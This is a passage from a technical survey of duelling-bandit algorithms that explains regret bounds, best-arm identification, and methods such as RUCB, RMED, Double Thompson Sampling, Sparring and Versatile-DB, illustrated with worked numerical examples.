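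In practice, the winner is usually a good choice of opponent. Komiyama and colleagues found that, in a set of six rankers from a scientific search engine, comparing each other arm with the winner ruled it out with the least regret. In samples of 16 rankers from a Microsoft dataset, another opponent was occasionally better, but the reduction in regret averaged less than 1.2%. In their simulations, a version of RMED that looks for the best opponents did much better on the circular example, but the simpler version, which relies mainly on the apparent winner, did better on every other dataset. Looking for better opponents requires occasional comparisons of every pair, which is wasteful when those opponents would reduce regret only slightly.

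### Weak regret can stop growing

The lower bound depends on every informative duel adding regret. Weak regret is zero for a duel between the winner and a challenger, so the learner can keep collecting evidence against every other arm without adding regret. Using weak regret in the formula above makes every term zero.

Chen and Frazier proved that a simple algorithm, Winner Stays, takes advantage of this. It scores each arm by its wins minus its losses and duels the two arms with the highest scores. Ties go to arms that have just duelled. As a result, an incumbent duels one challenger repeatedly until one of them is clearly ahead, and the winner then meets the next challenger. A round ends when every arm has taken part.

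An incumbent that survives a round increases its lead over the other arms by $K$. After ten rounds with four arms, a challenger would have to win about 40 more duels than it lost to replace it. An inferior challenger is very unlikely to do that against the Condorcet winner. Let $p$ be the smallest probability above one half in the preference matrix. The chance that the best arm is not the incumbent when round $\ell$ begins is at most $((1-p)/p)^{\ell-1}$, so with $p = 0.6$ the limit falls by a third each round. The duels needed to remove a wrong incumbent increase only in proportion to the number of rounds, so the expected regret adds up to a finite total:

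$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{weak}}] \;\le\; \frac{K}{(2p-1)^2} + \frac{pK^2}{(2p-1)^3}$$

This is binary regret, so it counts the duels that leave out the best arm. In the four-arm example, the limit is 1,300 such duels, however long the learner runs. The average includes some bad runs. Saad, Carpentier and colleagues observed that when there are many arms, a Condorcet winner that loses its early duels can go a very long time before it is chosen again.

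Their algorithm WR-TINF achieves weak regret of order $K/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's smallest gap. It makes two trial draws from a distribution that favours arms with good records. If both draws produce the same arm, the distribution has probably become too concentrated, so the algorithm picks one arm for the real duel from a flatter distribution. No algorithm can achieve a lower order across all matrices in which the winner beats every other arm by $\Delta$ and no other gap is larger than $\Delta$.

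The lesson of the four-arm example also applies to weak regret when each inferior arm has an opponent that beats it by much more than the winner does. The second algorithm of Saad, Carpentier and colleagues looks for the opponent that beats each arm by the largest margin. If every inferior arm loses to the winner by $\Delta_{\text{cw}}$ and to its strongest opponent by $\Delta_{\text{sub}}$, the regret is of order $K^2 \Delta_{\text{cw}}/\Delta_{\text{sub}}^2$, up to logarithmic factors. This is lower than $K/\Delta_{\text{cw}}$ when $\Delta_{\text{sub}}$ is more than $\sqrt{K}$ times $\Delta_{\text{cw}}$.

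An algorithm can have low weak regret but high average regret. Winner Stays never duels an arm with itself, so it still includes an inferior arm in every duel after finding the best one. In the four-arm example, each of these duels adds 0.05 to the average regret, which therefore grows without limit.

### The worst matrix for a given number of rounds

Both the $\log T$ bound and the constant bound on weak regret describe how regret behaves as $T$ grows with the preference matrix fixed. These bounds become very large as the gaps shrink. For a fixed $T$, however, showing a nearly perfect arm adds almost no regret, so the hardest matrices are those with intermediate gaps.

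Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that, for ordinary bandits with $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, every algorithm has regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$ on some problem. Suppose every arm gives a reward with probability $1/2$, except one that does so with probability $1/2 + \sqrt{K/T}$. Detecting a gap of that size takes about $T/K$ pulls of each arm, which uses up all $T$ rounds. The learner therefore loses about $\sqrt{K/T}$ per round for most of the run, or about $\sqrt{KT}$ in total.

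Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, gave a duelling-bandit algorithm whose expected average regret against the best fixed arm is at most $4\sqrt{KT} + 1$, even if an adversary changes the preference matrix every round. When the matrix is fixed and has a Condorcet winner, the same algorithm has regret of order $\sum_{i \ne 1} \log T / \Delta_{1i}$. This matches the lower bound of Komiyama and colleagues up to a constant factor when the winner is every arm's strongest opponent.

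With ten arms and a million rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 3,200, and the gap that makes the problem hardest is about 0.003, meaning 50.3% of people prefer the best arm. If the winner instead beats every arm by 0.1 and is the best opponent for all of them, the logarithmic bound is only about 310.

Weak regret is also of order $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case. The lower bound of $K/\Delta$ applies once $T$ reaches the order of $K/\Delta^2$, and setting $\Delta$ close to $\sqrt{K/T}$ makes this bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$. No single bound therefore covers all preference matrices, although weak regret stays bounded for any one of them.

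### The number of duels needed to find the winner

When the aim is to identify the best arm, every duel counts equally. The learner stops when it has enough evidence to name an arm, and its sample complexity is the number of duels it has used. Let $\delta$ be the highest acceptable probability of naming the wrong arm.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a common way to use best-arm identification to keep regret low. The learner identifies the best arm with error probability $\delta = 1/T$, then duels that arm with itself until the end. A mistake could add up to about $T$ to the regret, but because its probability is $1/T$, it adds at most about 1 to the expected regret. The learner has to know $T$ in advance, and any upper bound on the duels needed for identification also bounds the regret. With $\delta = 1/T$, $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log T$, which is the amount of evidence in the lower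 bound above.

The most direct way to identify a Condorcet winner is to confirm that it beats every other arm. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, this takes

$$H_{\text{cw}} = \ln(1/\delta) \sum_{i \neq 1} \frac{1}{\Delta_{1i}^2}$$

duels. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, credit an algorithm with this guarantee to Arnab Maiti and colleagues in 2024. It is the best possible order when the winner is every arm's strongest opponent. Otherwise, a single near-tie with the winner can make the sum enormous, even if the arm in question loses badly to something else.

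A learner can instead rule out each inferior arm by showing that it loses to some opponent. But it does not know in advance which opponents are strong, and looking for them takes duels as well. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen separated the two costs. Rank the opponents of arm $i$ by how heavily they beat it, and let $\Delta_{i,(s)}$ be the size of the gap for the $s$-th strongest. If the learner is content with any of the top $s_i$ opponents, certifying the losses takes about

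$$H_{\text{certify}} = \sum_{i \neq 1} \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta_{i,(s_i)}^2}$$

duels, and finding the opponents takes about

$$H_{\text{explore}} = \sum_{i \neq 1} \frac{K}{s_i\, \Delta_{i,(s_i)}^2} \;+\; \max_{i \neq 1} \frac{K \ln(1/\delta)}{s_i\, \Delta_{i,(s_i)}^2}$$

The factor $K/s_i$ is roughly the number of opponents the learner must try before it meets one of the $s_i$ suitable ones. Accepting weaker opponents shortens the search but lengthens the certification. The algorithm automatically finds the best balance, or confirms the winner directly if that is more efficient.

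Suppose there are 1,000 arms, the winner beats each of the others with probability 0.51, and $\delta$ is 5%. Each inferior arm also has some strong opponents that beat it with probability 0.9, and it ties with the other inferior arms, apart from those it beats. Without the constant and logarithmic factors, the formulas give:

| Number of duels | One strong opponent per arm | 100 strong opponents per arm |
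|---|---|---|
| Confirming the winner directly | 30 million | 30 million |
| Finding strong opponents | 6.3 million | 63,000 |
| Certifying the losses | 19,000 | 19,000 |

When each arm has one strong opponent, almost all the duels go towards finding it. Knowing the right opponents in advance would reduce the total from 6.3 million duels to 19,000. These figures are useful only for comparison, because the guarantee omits logarithmic factors, one of them raised to the sixth power.

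The duels used for searching are unavoidable. For any matrix without ties, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen showed how to rearrange the strong opponents so that every algorithm that meets the error limit has a probability of at least $\delta$ of needing about as many duels as the lower bound for exploration. They also found that the average number of duels may not reflect this requirement. For an earlier algorithm by Zohar Karnin, the expected number of duels depends only on certifying losses to the strongest opponents when $\delta$ is very small. A limit that holds in all but a fraction $\delta$ of runs must also include the second term of $H_{\text{explore}}$, and can be larger by a factor of up to $K$.

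In their simulations, the new algorithm used fewer duels than the one by Maiti and colleagues. Karnin's algorithm was competitive with 64 arms when strong opponents were easy to exploit, but the number of duels it needed grew much faster as the number of arms rose towards 900. The researchers had scaled down the theoretical constants of all three methods, which would otherwise have been too conservative.

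### One search for several goals

Wang and Ding built a single identification stage that serves all these goals. It starts with any arm as champion and divides the others into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The arms in each block compete in a knockout tournament, and the winner is then tested against the champion. The Condorcet winner is either the first champion or a member of one block, and once it becomes champion, it remains champion as long as the tests involving it are correct. This holds even if preferences among the other arms are cyclic. The algorithm assigns larger blocks a larger share of the permitted error, which keeps the total number of duels proportional to $K$.

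| Goal | What the algorithm does after identification | Order of the expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the winner with error at most $\delta$ | Stops | $\frac{K}{\Delta^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta + \log\frac1\Delta\right)$ |
| Low weak regret | Keeps the champion in nearly every duel and tests challengers | $\frac{K}{\Delta^2}\log\frac1\Delta$ |
| Low strong regret over a known $T$ | Duels the champion with itself | $\frac{K}{\Delta^2}\left(\log T + \log\frac1\Delta\right)$ |

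The regret in the table is binary. The weak-regret guarantee improves on the $K^2$ of Winner Stays. The same run can also identify the best arm with a stated confidence.

The weakness is that $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between any two arms, including two that are both far from the best. The knockout tests may take a very long time to separate two nearly tied losers, although the result makes no difference. With the winner's gap held at 0.30, the average time to identify the winner rose about 4.6-fold each time $\Delta$ halved. If the learner knows a lower limit on the winner's gap, it can cut such tests short, and the time needed then depends on that limit instead of on $\Delta$. How to learn a suitable limit during the run without losing the guarantees is an open problem.

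The guarantee for strong regret also holds only on average. If identification returns the wrong arm, the algorithm keeps duelling that arm with itself, and the results look exactly as they would for the right arm. Such mistakes are rare, but when one occurs, the regret for that run can come close to $T$.

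## Which algorithms come close to the lowest possible regret?

When there is a Condorcet winner and the gaps stay fixed, the regret of any consistent algorithm grows at least on the order of $K \log T$. The first duelling-bandit algorithms matched this rate only under strong assumptions about how orderly the preferences are. Later algorithms require only that a Condorcet winner exists, and a few do not require even that.

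### Eliminating arms

The earliest algorithms start with every arm as a possible winner and remove arms until one is left. Interleaved Filter, which Yue and colleagues published along with the $K$-armed problem, picks a random arm as the reference and duels it with all the others. Arms that clearly lose to the reference are removed. When an arm clearly beats the reference, it becomes the new reference and the old one is removed. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues describe this as a form of hill climbing in *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*. Under strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, the references improve quickly, and each one eliminates a constant fraction of the remaining arms on average. The expected regret is then of order $K \log T / \Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between the winner and any other arm.

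Beat the Mean, which Yue and Joachims published in 2011, scores each arm by its average win rate against the remaining arms. It always tests the arm with the fewest duels so far, and removes an arm once its average is clearly too low. The Condorcet winner should remain, because it wins more than half its duels against any set of opponents. Beat the Mean still needs a total order and the triangle inequality, but it accepts the relaxed form of transitivity with the factor $\gamma$. This weaker assumption raises the regret bound to order $\gamma^7 K \log T / \Delta_{\min}$.

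For the search rankers that Zoghi and colleagues measured, the factor $\gamma^7$ is enormous:

| Number of rankers | Measured $\gamma$ | $\gamma^7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.85 | 63,000 |
| 32 | 11.6 | 28 million |
| 64 | 47.3 | 530 billion |

Their experiments ran for up to 4.5 million rounds. Each round adds at most 0.5 to the regret, so no algorithm could have accumulated more than 2.25 million. If the bound's unstated constant were 1, the bound for 16 rankers would be over 30 million and would therefore guarantee nothing, although the algorithm's actual regret may be far lower. The user also has to supply $\gamma$. If it is too low, the algorithm may choose the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner, and if it is too high, the algorithm wastes duels.

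SAVAGE, which Tanguy Urvoy and colleagues published in 2013, has a version that assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. It duels random pairs and removes an arm as soon as any other arm clearly beats it. This is safe without transitivity, since an arm that loses to another cannot be the Condorcet winner. But the learner may have to test every pair, and the regret bound rises to the order of $K^2 \log T$.

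The weaker assumption matters in practice. Zoghi and colleagues found that, at every subset size, more than 97% of the subsets of their 64 rankers had a Condorcet winner. The share with a total order fell rapidly as the subsets grew, because a single cycle among the arms is enough to break the order.

All three elimination algorithms need to know $T$ in advance. If the user sets it too high, the algorithms explore for too long, and if too low, they may stop before finding the best arm.

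### Optimism about every pair

Relative Upper Confidence Bound, or RUCB, removes no arm permanently and does not need $T$. Zoghi and colleagues adapted it from UCB, an ordinary bandit algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its payout. RUCB keeps a table in which $w_{ij}$ counts the duels that arm $i$ has won against arm $j$. In round $t$, it does the following:

1. It computes an optimistic win probability for each arm against each other arm:

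$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}}$$

The first term is the observed win rate. The second is a bonus that shrinks each time the pair duels and grows slowly between duels. The constant $\alpha$ scales the bonus. An arm's value against itself is always one half.

2. It chooses as champion any arm whose optimistic value is at least one half against every opponent. If there is none, it picks an arm at random.
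3. It chooses as challenger the arm with the highest optimistic value against the champion. The champion itself is eligible, with its value of one half.
4. It duels the two and adds the result to the table.

Suppose three arms have fought 100 duels, and $\alpha$ is 0.51, the value in the experiments of Zoghi and colleagues.

| Pair | Duels won | Optimistic value of the first arm | Optimistic value of the second arm |
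|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18 to 12 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| A and C | 21 to 9 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| B and C | 32 to 8 | 1.04 | 0.44 |

In round 101, A and B can each be champion, but C cannot, because even its optimistic value against B is below one half. Suppose RUCB picks A. It then picks B as the challenger, because B's optimistic value against A is 0.68, higher than C's 0.58 and A's own 0.50. If A wins the duel, B's value against A falls to 0.66. In round 102, RUCB might pick B as champion. A would then be the challenger, with a value of 0.89, so the two leading arms would meet again.

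Now suppose that by round 451 A has won 198 of 330 duels with B and 56 of 80 with C, while the record between B and C is unchanged. The optimistic values of B and C against A are both just under 0.50, so A is the only possible champion and also the strongest challenger. RUCB therefore pits A against itself, which adds no regret. But the bonuses keep growing with $\ln t$, and after 80 such rounds C's optimistic value against A passes 0.50 and RUCB tests C again. These tests become rarer over time and produce the logarithmic regret.

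The first version of RUCB, from 2013, had a regret bound of order $K^2 \log T$, because the proof allowed every pair to duel about $\log T$ times. With 64 arms there are 2,016 pairs, of which only 63 include the winner. Komiyama and colleagues credit a 2014 version, which randomises the choice of champion, with reducing the part of the bound that grows with $T$ to order $K \log T$. When they ran both versions, they found little difference, so the change mostly improved the proven bound.

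The regret bound still had a separate term of order $K^2$. With 64 arms and a million rounds, that term is about 4,100, ignoring constants, while $K \ln T$ is about 900. MergeRUCB, a 2015 successor, avoids the $K^2$ term by dividing the arms into small groups, comparing arms only within their group, and regrouping those that remain.

The theory also says little about the setting that worked well in the experiments. The 2013 guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ includes the possible regret from an initial period of

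$$\left(\frac{(4\alpha-1)K^2}{(2\alpha-1)\,\delta}\right)^{1/(2\alpha-1)}$$

rounds. With 64 arms and $\delta$ at 5%, this is about 250,000 rounds when $\alpha = 1$, but about $10^{331}$ when $\alpha = 0.51$.

### Adding up the evidence

RUCB rules out a champion only when a single opponent clearly beats it. Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence, or RMED, combines the evidence from all the opponents that are ahead of an arm. Komiyama and colleagues took this idea from their lower bound, which requires about $\ln T$ of evidence against each inferior arm. Writing $\hat p_{ij}$ for the observed win rate and $N_{ij}$ for the number of duels, they defined the empirical divergence of arm $i$ as

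$$I_i = \sum_{j:\, \hat p_{ij} \le 1/2} N_{ij}\, d(\hat p_{ij}, \tfrac12)$$

The quantity $e^{-I_i}$ acts as the likelihood that arm $i$ is the Condorcet winner. An arm stays a candidate while

$$I_i - \min_j I_j \;\le\; \ln t + f(K)$$

where $f(K)$ is an allowance for the number of arms.

In the table of 100 duels, A is ahead of both other arms, so its divergence is 0. B has a divergence of 0.6 from its losses to A. C has 2.5 from its losses to A and 7.7 from its losses to B, for a total of 10.2. With the allowance that Komiyama and colleagues used in their tests, the limit is 5.5, so only A and B remain candidates.

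RMED works through the candidates in turn. The simplest version, RMED1, duels the candidate with the arm that has the lowest divergence if that arm is ahead of the candidate or if no arm is. The arm with the lowest divergence therefore duels itself when it is the candidate and no other arm is ahead of it. In all other cases, RMED1 chooses the opponent with the best record against the candidate. When C drops out of the candidates, RMED1 stops starting duels with it, but the limit rises with $\ln t$, so C eventually becomes a candidate again.

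RMED1 attains the exact constant of the lower bound when the Condorcet winner is every arm's most efficient opponent. For other preference matrices, Komiyama and colleagues proved the same result for a version of RMED that estimates the best opponents in an initial phase and needs to know $T$. They believed RMED2, which keeps updating those estimates, is also optimal, but did not prove it.

These results apply to very long runs. RMED begins by duelling every pair, and its bound also includes a term that can grow exponentially with the number of arms if $f(K)$ is too small. When Komiyama and colleagues set $f(K)$ to zero, the regret with 128 rankers was 100 times the regret with 16. A small positive value largely removed the problem.

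### Sampling a preference matrix

Thompson sampling draws one possible state of the world from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) presents an algorithm that uses two separate draws in each round. For each pair, the algorithm represents its beliefs about the win probability as a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that narrows around the observed win rate as duels accumulate.

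To choose the first arm, the algorithm counts how many opponents each arm could beat according to RUCB's optimistic values, and keeps the arms with the highest count. It then samples a win probability for every pair of arms and picks whichever of the remaining arms beats the most opponents in that sample. For the second arm, it samples each arm's probability of beating the first and picks the arm with the highest value, excluding any already established to beat the first arm. The first arm's own value is set to one half, so it duels itself if all the other values are lower.

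In the table of 100 duels, the first count leaves A and B as candidates. If the algorithm picks A, there is about an 85% chance that B and C both then draw less than one half, so A will probably duel itself. RUCB would need much more evidence before allowing this. Sui and colleagues consider this a weakness, because RUCB keeps adding regret long after the best arm is in the lead.

If an arm that is not the winner duels itself early on, the learner could get stuck on it. Wu and Liu proved that the expected number of such duels stays bounded as $T$ grows, because the sampled probability that a better arm beats it will eventually exceed one half. The optimistic filter keeps the learner from favoring an arm that beats many opponents but loses to the winner. Suppose arm 1 beats all the others with probability 0.501, while arm 2 always beats everything except arm 1. In most random draws, arm 2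 would beat more opponents than arm 1. The filter removes arm 2 once it has lost to arm 1 often enough.

The algorithm aims at a Copeland winner, so it also works when preferences form a cycle. Wu and Liu measured regret by how many more opponents a Copeland winner beats than the chosen arms do. If no two arms tie, the regret is of order $K^2 \log T$. When there is a Condorcet winner, they reduced this to $K \log T + K^2 \log\log T$. The second term grows only as $\log\log T$ because the algorithm picks an inferior arm first in only about $\log T$ rounds, and choosing that arm's opponent is a bandit problem that lasts just those rounds. Researchers have since used the method to choose pairs of responses when training language models.

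RUCB is less suitable when there is no Condorcet winner, because once every arm has clearly lost to another, no arm qualifies as champion and RUCB picks one at random. Its extension CCB looks for a Copeland winner instead. Komiyama's group extended RMED in the same way, and the regret of their extension matches their lower bound for Copeland winners.

### Two bandit algorithms playing each other

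Ordinary bandit algorithms can choose the arms in a duelling bandit problem if a win counts as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0. But an arm's reward then depends on its opponent, which keeps changing. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2018, first presented in 2014) offered three methods for handling this. It assumed that each arm $x$ has a utility $u_x$ between 0 and 1 and beats arm $y$ with probability $(1 + u_x - u_y)/2$.

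Doubler divides the run into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each duel, the left arm is a random pick from the arms that the right side played in the previous phase, and a bandit algorithm chooses the right arm. Because the left arm is drawn from the same mixture throughout a phase, each right arm has a fixed chance of winning, which is the setting the bandit algorithm was designed for. With UCB on the right, the regret is of order $\log^2 T \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$, a factor of $\log T$ above the lowest possible order. Doubler can also handle infinitely many arms if the bandit algorithm can.

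MultiSBM removes the extra factor when the list of arms is finite. It runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left arm. The current left arm's algorithm chooses the right arm, which becomes the left arm in the next round. Running $K$ algorithms does not multiply the regret by $K$, because the algorithms for inferior arms run so rarely that they add little. As the best arm appears more often on the left, its algorithm learns to choose the best arm on the right as well, which puts that arm on the left again. The total regret is of order $\log T \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$.

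In *Dueling Bandits*, Du, Wang and Huang (2020) improved both Doubler and MultiSBM. Their version of Doubler first identifies the best arm in each phase and then plays it for the rest of the phase, which reduces the regret to the order of $\log T$. Their version of MultiSBM uses the result of each duel to update the algorithms of both arms, since a win for one is a loss for the other. This nearly halves the constant in the regret bound.

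Sparring is the simplest of the three. One bandit algorithm chooses the left arm, another chooses the right, and each receives 1 if its arm wins and 0 if it loses. Sparring had the lowest regret in all of Ailon and colleagues' experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it when preferences are stable. They conjectured that its regret would be about the combined regret of the two algorithms. But neither algorithm receives rewards with a fixed average, and the researchers could not rule out that both might keep choosing poor arms.

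Saha and Gaillard found a way to prove such a bound that does not require fixed averages. Suppose the two players choose arms $x$ and $y$, and count a loss as 1. Their losses always add up to 1. Had each played some arm $k$ against the opponent it actually faced, their expected losses would have added up to $p_{xk} + p_{yk}$. The difference is

$$1 - p_{xk} - p_{yk} = \Delta_{kx} + \Delta_{ky}$$

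which is twice the average regret of the duel compared with $k$. The expected regret of the pair is therefore exactly the mean of the two players' regrets, whatever the preference matrix. This holds even if the matrix changes every round.

So any bandit algorithm with a guarantee against arbitrary rewards gives Sparring the same guarantee. One older such algorithm, EXP3, gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, but Sui and colleagues report that it performs much worse in practice than algorithms designed for stable rewards. Saha and Gaillard instead used a method by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin that adapts to both arbitrary and stable rewards. Each player keeps a running estimate of every arm's total loss and draws arms at random, favouring those with low totals. Since a player observes only the loss of the arm it chose, it divides that loss by the probability of having chosen the arm. This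 makes the estimates correct on average, even for arms it rarely chooses.

The result is Versatile-DB, the algorithm behind the two bounds given earlier for changing and stable preferences. It needs no advance information about which kind applies. According to Saha and Gaillard, earlier bounds that assumed only a Condorcet winner all grew with $K^2$, with $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$, or with both. Under the same assumption, the leading term for Versatile-DB is $4\log T/\Delta_i$ for each inferior arm. When the winner is every arm's best opponent and the gaps are small, this is about 16 times the lower bound, so RMED remains closer to the lower bound in very long runs.

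If someone falsifies results, the bound rises by at most $2C$, where $C$ measures the total falsification. In an earlier algorithm's bound, $C$ was multiplied by about $K^2/\Delta_{\min}$, which is 1,000 for ten arms and a smallest gap of 0.1.

This settles the conjecture for one well-chosen pair of algorithms, but not for Sparring with UCB, which has done well in experiments. A related method, Self-Sparring, draws both arms from a single Thompson sampler. Its regret is of order $K \log T$ as $T$ grows, but in 2018 Sui and colleagues still listed a finite-$T$ bound as an open question.

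### More than two arms, or only a few updates

Some systems show people several options and record only the favourite. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* reduces this case to ordinary duels by filling all the places with copies of just two arms. With four places, two copies of each arm, and a random pair of places deciding the winner, one third of the contests are between identical copies, which shrinks a gap of 0.10 to 0.067. The gap never shrinks by more than half, however many places there are, so Versatile-DB keeps its guarantees up to a constant factor. But the learner gains nothing from showing more than two options. In the version Du and colleagues studied, the learner sees the result for every pair on display, and their regret bound improves as more arms appear together.

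For a Borda winner, the 2026 paper uses a different algorithm, SA-MiDEX. It starts by assuming that preferences are stable and estimates each arm's Borda score, which is its average win rate against random opponents. If later results drift from the early ones, it switches permanently to a cautious method, and regret can then grow as fast as $T^{2/3}$. No algorithm can improve on that exponent when preferences change, because estimating Borda scores requires continuing to show all kinds of arms, including poor ones.

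Large systems may also be unable to update after every duel. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, let the learner choose duels in only $B$ batches and see the results at the end of each one. Their basic algorithm duels every surviving pair equally often, removes the clear losers, and makes the next batch of duels per pair $T^{1/B}$ times as large. Its regret is at most

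$$3KT^{1/B}\ln(6TK^2B)\sum_{i \ne 1} \frac{1}{\Delta_{1i}}$$

With a million rounds, the factor $T^{1/B}$ is 1,000 for two batches, 10 for six and about 2.7 for fourteen. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a factor of this kind is unavoidable, even under strong stochastic transitivity. About $\log T$ batches are therefore enough to keep the extra regret from delayed feedback small, which makes duelling bandits practical when people answer in parallel. If strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality hold, the learner can use fewer duels by comparing the surviving arms with a small random sample of arms instead of with one another.

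### Guarantees and experiments

The table gives the order of each regret bound. Where it shows only $K$ and $T$, the bound also depends on the gaps.

| Algorithm | Assumption | Target | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Strong transitivity, triangle inequality, known $T$ | Condorcet | $K \log T/\Delta_{\min}$ |
| Beat the Mean | Total order, relaxed transitivity, triangle inequality, known $\gamma$ and $T$ | Condorcet | $\gamma^7 K \log T/\Delta_{\min}$ |
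| SAVAGE | Condorcet winner, known $T$ | Condorcet | $K^2 \log T$ |
| RUCB (2014) | Condorcet winner | Condorcet | $K^2 + K \log T$ |
| RMED1 | Condorcet winner | Condorcet | $K \log T$, plus a term slightly above $K^2$ |
| Double Thompson Sampling | No ties | Copeland | $K^2 \log T$ |
| Doubler | Utilities, linear link function | Highest utility | $\log^2 T \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ |
| MultiSBM | Utilities, linear link function | Highest utility | $\log T \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ |
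| Versatile-DB | Stable, with a Condorcet winner | Condorcet | $\log T \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ |
| Versatile-DB | None | Best fixed arm | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| SA-MiDEX | None | Borda | $T^{2/3}$ for changing preferences, $\log^2 T$ for stable ones |
| Batched elimination | Condorcet winner, known $T$ | Condorcet | $K T^{1/B} \log T \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ |

Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on 64 rankers, each of which ordered documents by a single feature such as PageRank. They estimated the preference matrix from 4,000 interleaved comparisons of each pair, using clicks simulated by a model of user behaviour, and then used the matrix to simulate duels. Over 100 runs with 16, 32 and 64 rankers, RUCB accumulated between a fifth and a tenth of SAVAGE's regret in the long run and reached higher accuracy in about 20% of the time SAVAGE took. Beat the Mean did worse than SAVAGE.

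Komiyama and colleagues compared RMED with six earlier methods. Their data included six rankers from a scientific search engine, sets of 16 and 64 Microsoft rankers, and 16 kinds of sushi ranked by 5,000 people. RMED1 had less than half the regret of RUCB, the best of the earlier methods, on every dataset except the circular four-arm example.

Ailon and colleagues used the same six search rankers and found Sparring best over 32,000 rounds, but they did not include RUCB or SAVAGE. Sparring did worse than RUCB in tests by Komiyama and colleagues, which may be partly due to their settings. If they used the original formula for Sparring, their choice of constant made its exploration bonus about 2.2 times as large as RUCB's for the same number of trials.

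Saha and Gaillard found that Versatile-DB generally had the lowest regret in simulations with ten arms, though Double Thompson Sampling came close in some cases. Versatile-DB kept its lead when they reversed 20% or 40% of the answers at random.

In the ranker tests, the duels came from a fixed matrix with a Condorcet winner, and Komiyama and colleagues excluded the few sets of Microsoft rankers without one. The results are good evidence that RUCB and RMED waste far fewer duels than the elimination methods under those conditions. The tests do not show how the algorithms would perform with real users whose preferences shift during the run.

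## What changes when there are too many options to try one by one?

When arms are unrelated, a learner has to test each one, so its regret grows with the number of arms. That is tolerable for 64 search rankers, but a language model that picks each of 100 tokens, or word fragments, from a vocabulary of 50,000 can write about $10^{470}$ different responses. No learner could try them all even once, and the worst-case regret bound, of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, guarantees nothing once $K$ reaches $T$. Learning is possible only if the result of one duel also gives the learner information about responses it has never compared.

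### Describing options by their features

The usual assumption is that a list of $d$ measurable features determines how much people value an option. Each option is then a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and its utility is the weighted sum $x^\top\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ holds the unknown weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-y)^\top \theta^*}}$$

The answer depends only on the feature difference $z = x - y$. If two coffees differ only in sweetness, a duel between them gives information about the weight on sweetness, and so about every other pair of coffees that differ in sweetness. The learner has $d$ weights to estimate, however many options there are. Liu and colleagues point out that this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

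Features can also describe the context, such as the user visiting a website or the prompt a language model has to answer. For language models, the features are usually numbers the network computes from the prompt and response. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, so $d$ can be large too.

An information matrix records what the learner has asked so far. In its simplest form, it adds up the feature differences of all past duels:

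$$V = \sum_{s} z_s z_s^\top, \qquad \|z\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$$

The second quantity measures the remaining uncertainty about a pair with feature difference $z$. Multiplying it by a factor $\eta$, which depends on the required confidence, gives the confidence width. This width is the distance from the estimated utility difference to either end of its confidence interval.

Suppose the café owner has run 100 duels between coffees one unit apart in strength, and four between coffees one unit apart in sweetness. The matrix then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ for a unit of strength and $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ for a unit of sweetness. The uncertainty for two coffees that differ by one unit in both is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.25} = 0.51$, even though the owner has never compared such a pair.

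### The most uncertain pair of plausible winners

Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, used these widths to choose duels. In each round, the learner sees a new set of $K$ options and picks two. The paper measures average regret in utility against the best option in that round's set.

An ordinary bandit algorithm for logistic rewards would fail here if it treated each pair as an arm and a win for the first option as the reward. It would learn to duel the best option with the worst, since that gives the highest chance of a win. Saha's Maximum-Informative-Pair rule, which later tests on language models call InfoMax, starts with some random duels and then repeats three steps:

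1. It fits the weights $\hat\theta$ to all the answers so far.
2. It keeps as plausible winners the options $x$ for which $(x-y)^\top\hat\theta + \eta\,\|x-y\|_{V^{-1}} > 0$ against every other option $y$.
3. It duels the two plausible winners with the largest $\|x-y\|_{V^{-1}}$.

The third step limits regret as well as gathering information. Let $x^*$ be the best option and $(x_t, y_t)$ the pair that duels. As long as the confidence intervals are correct, both $x = x_t$ and $x = y_t$ satisfy

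$$(x^*-x)^\top\theta^* \;\le\; 2\eta\,\|x^*-x\|_{V^{-1}} \;\le\; 2\eta\,\|x_t-y_t\|_{V^{-1}}$$

The first inequality holds because $x$ could still be the winner. The second holds because $x^*$ is also a plausible winner, and the rule chose the most uncertain pair. The learner can therefore choose a poor option only while it is uncertain about that option, and each choice reduces the uncertainty. Over $T$ rounds, the uncertainties of the chosen pairs add up to at most about $\sqrt{dT}$. Since $\eta$ grows with $\sqrt d$, the regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors.

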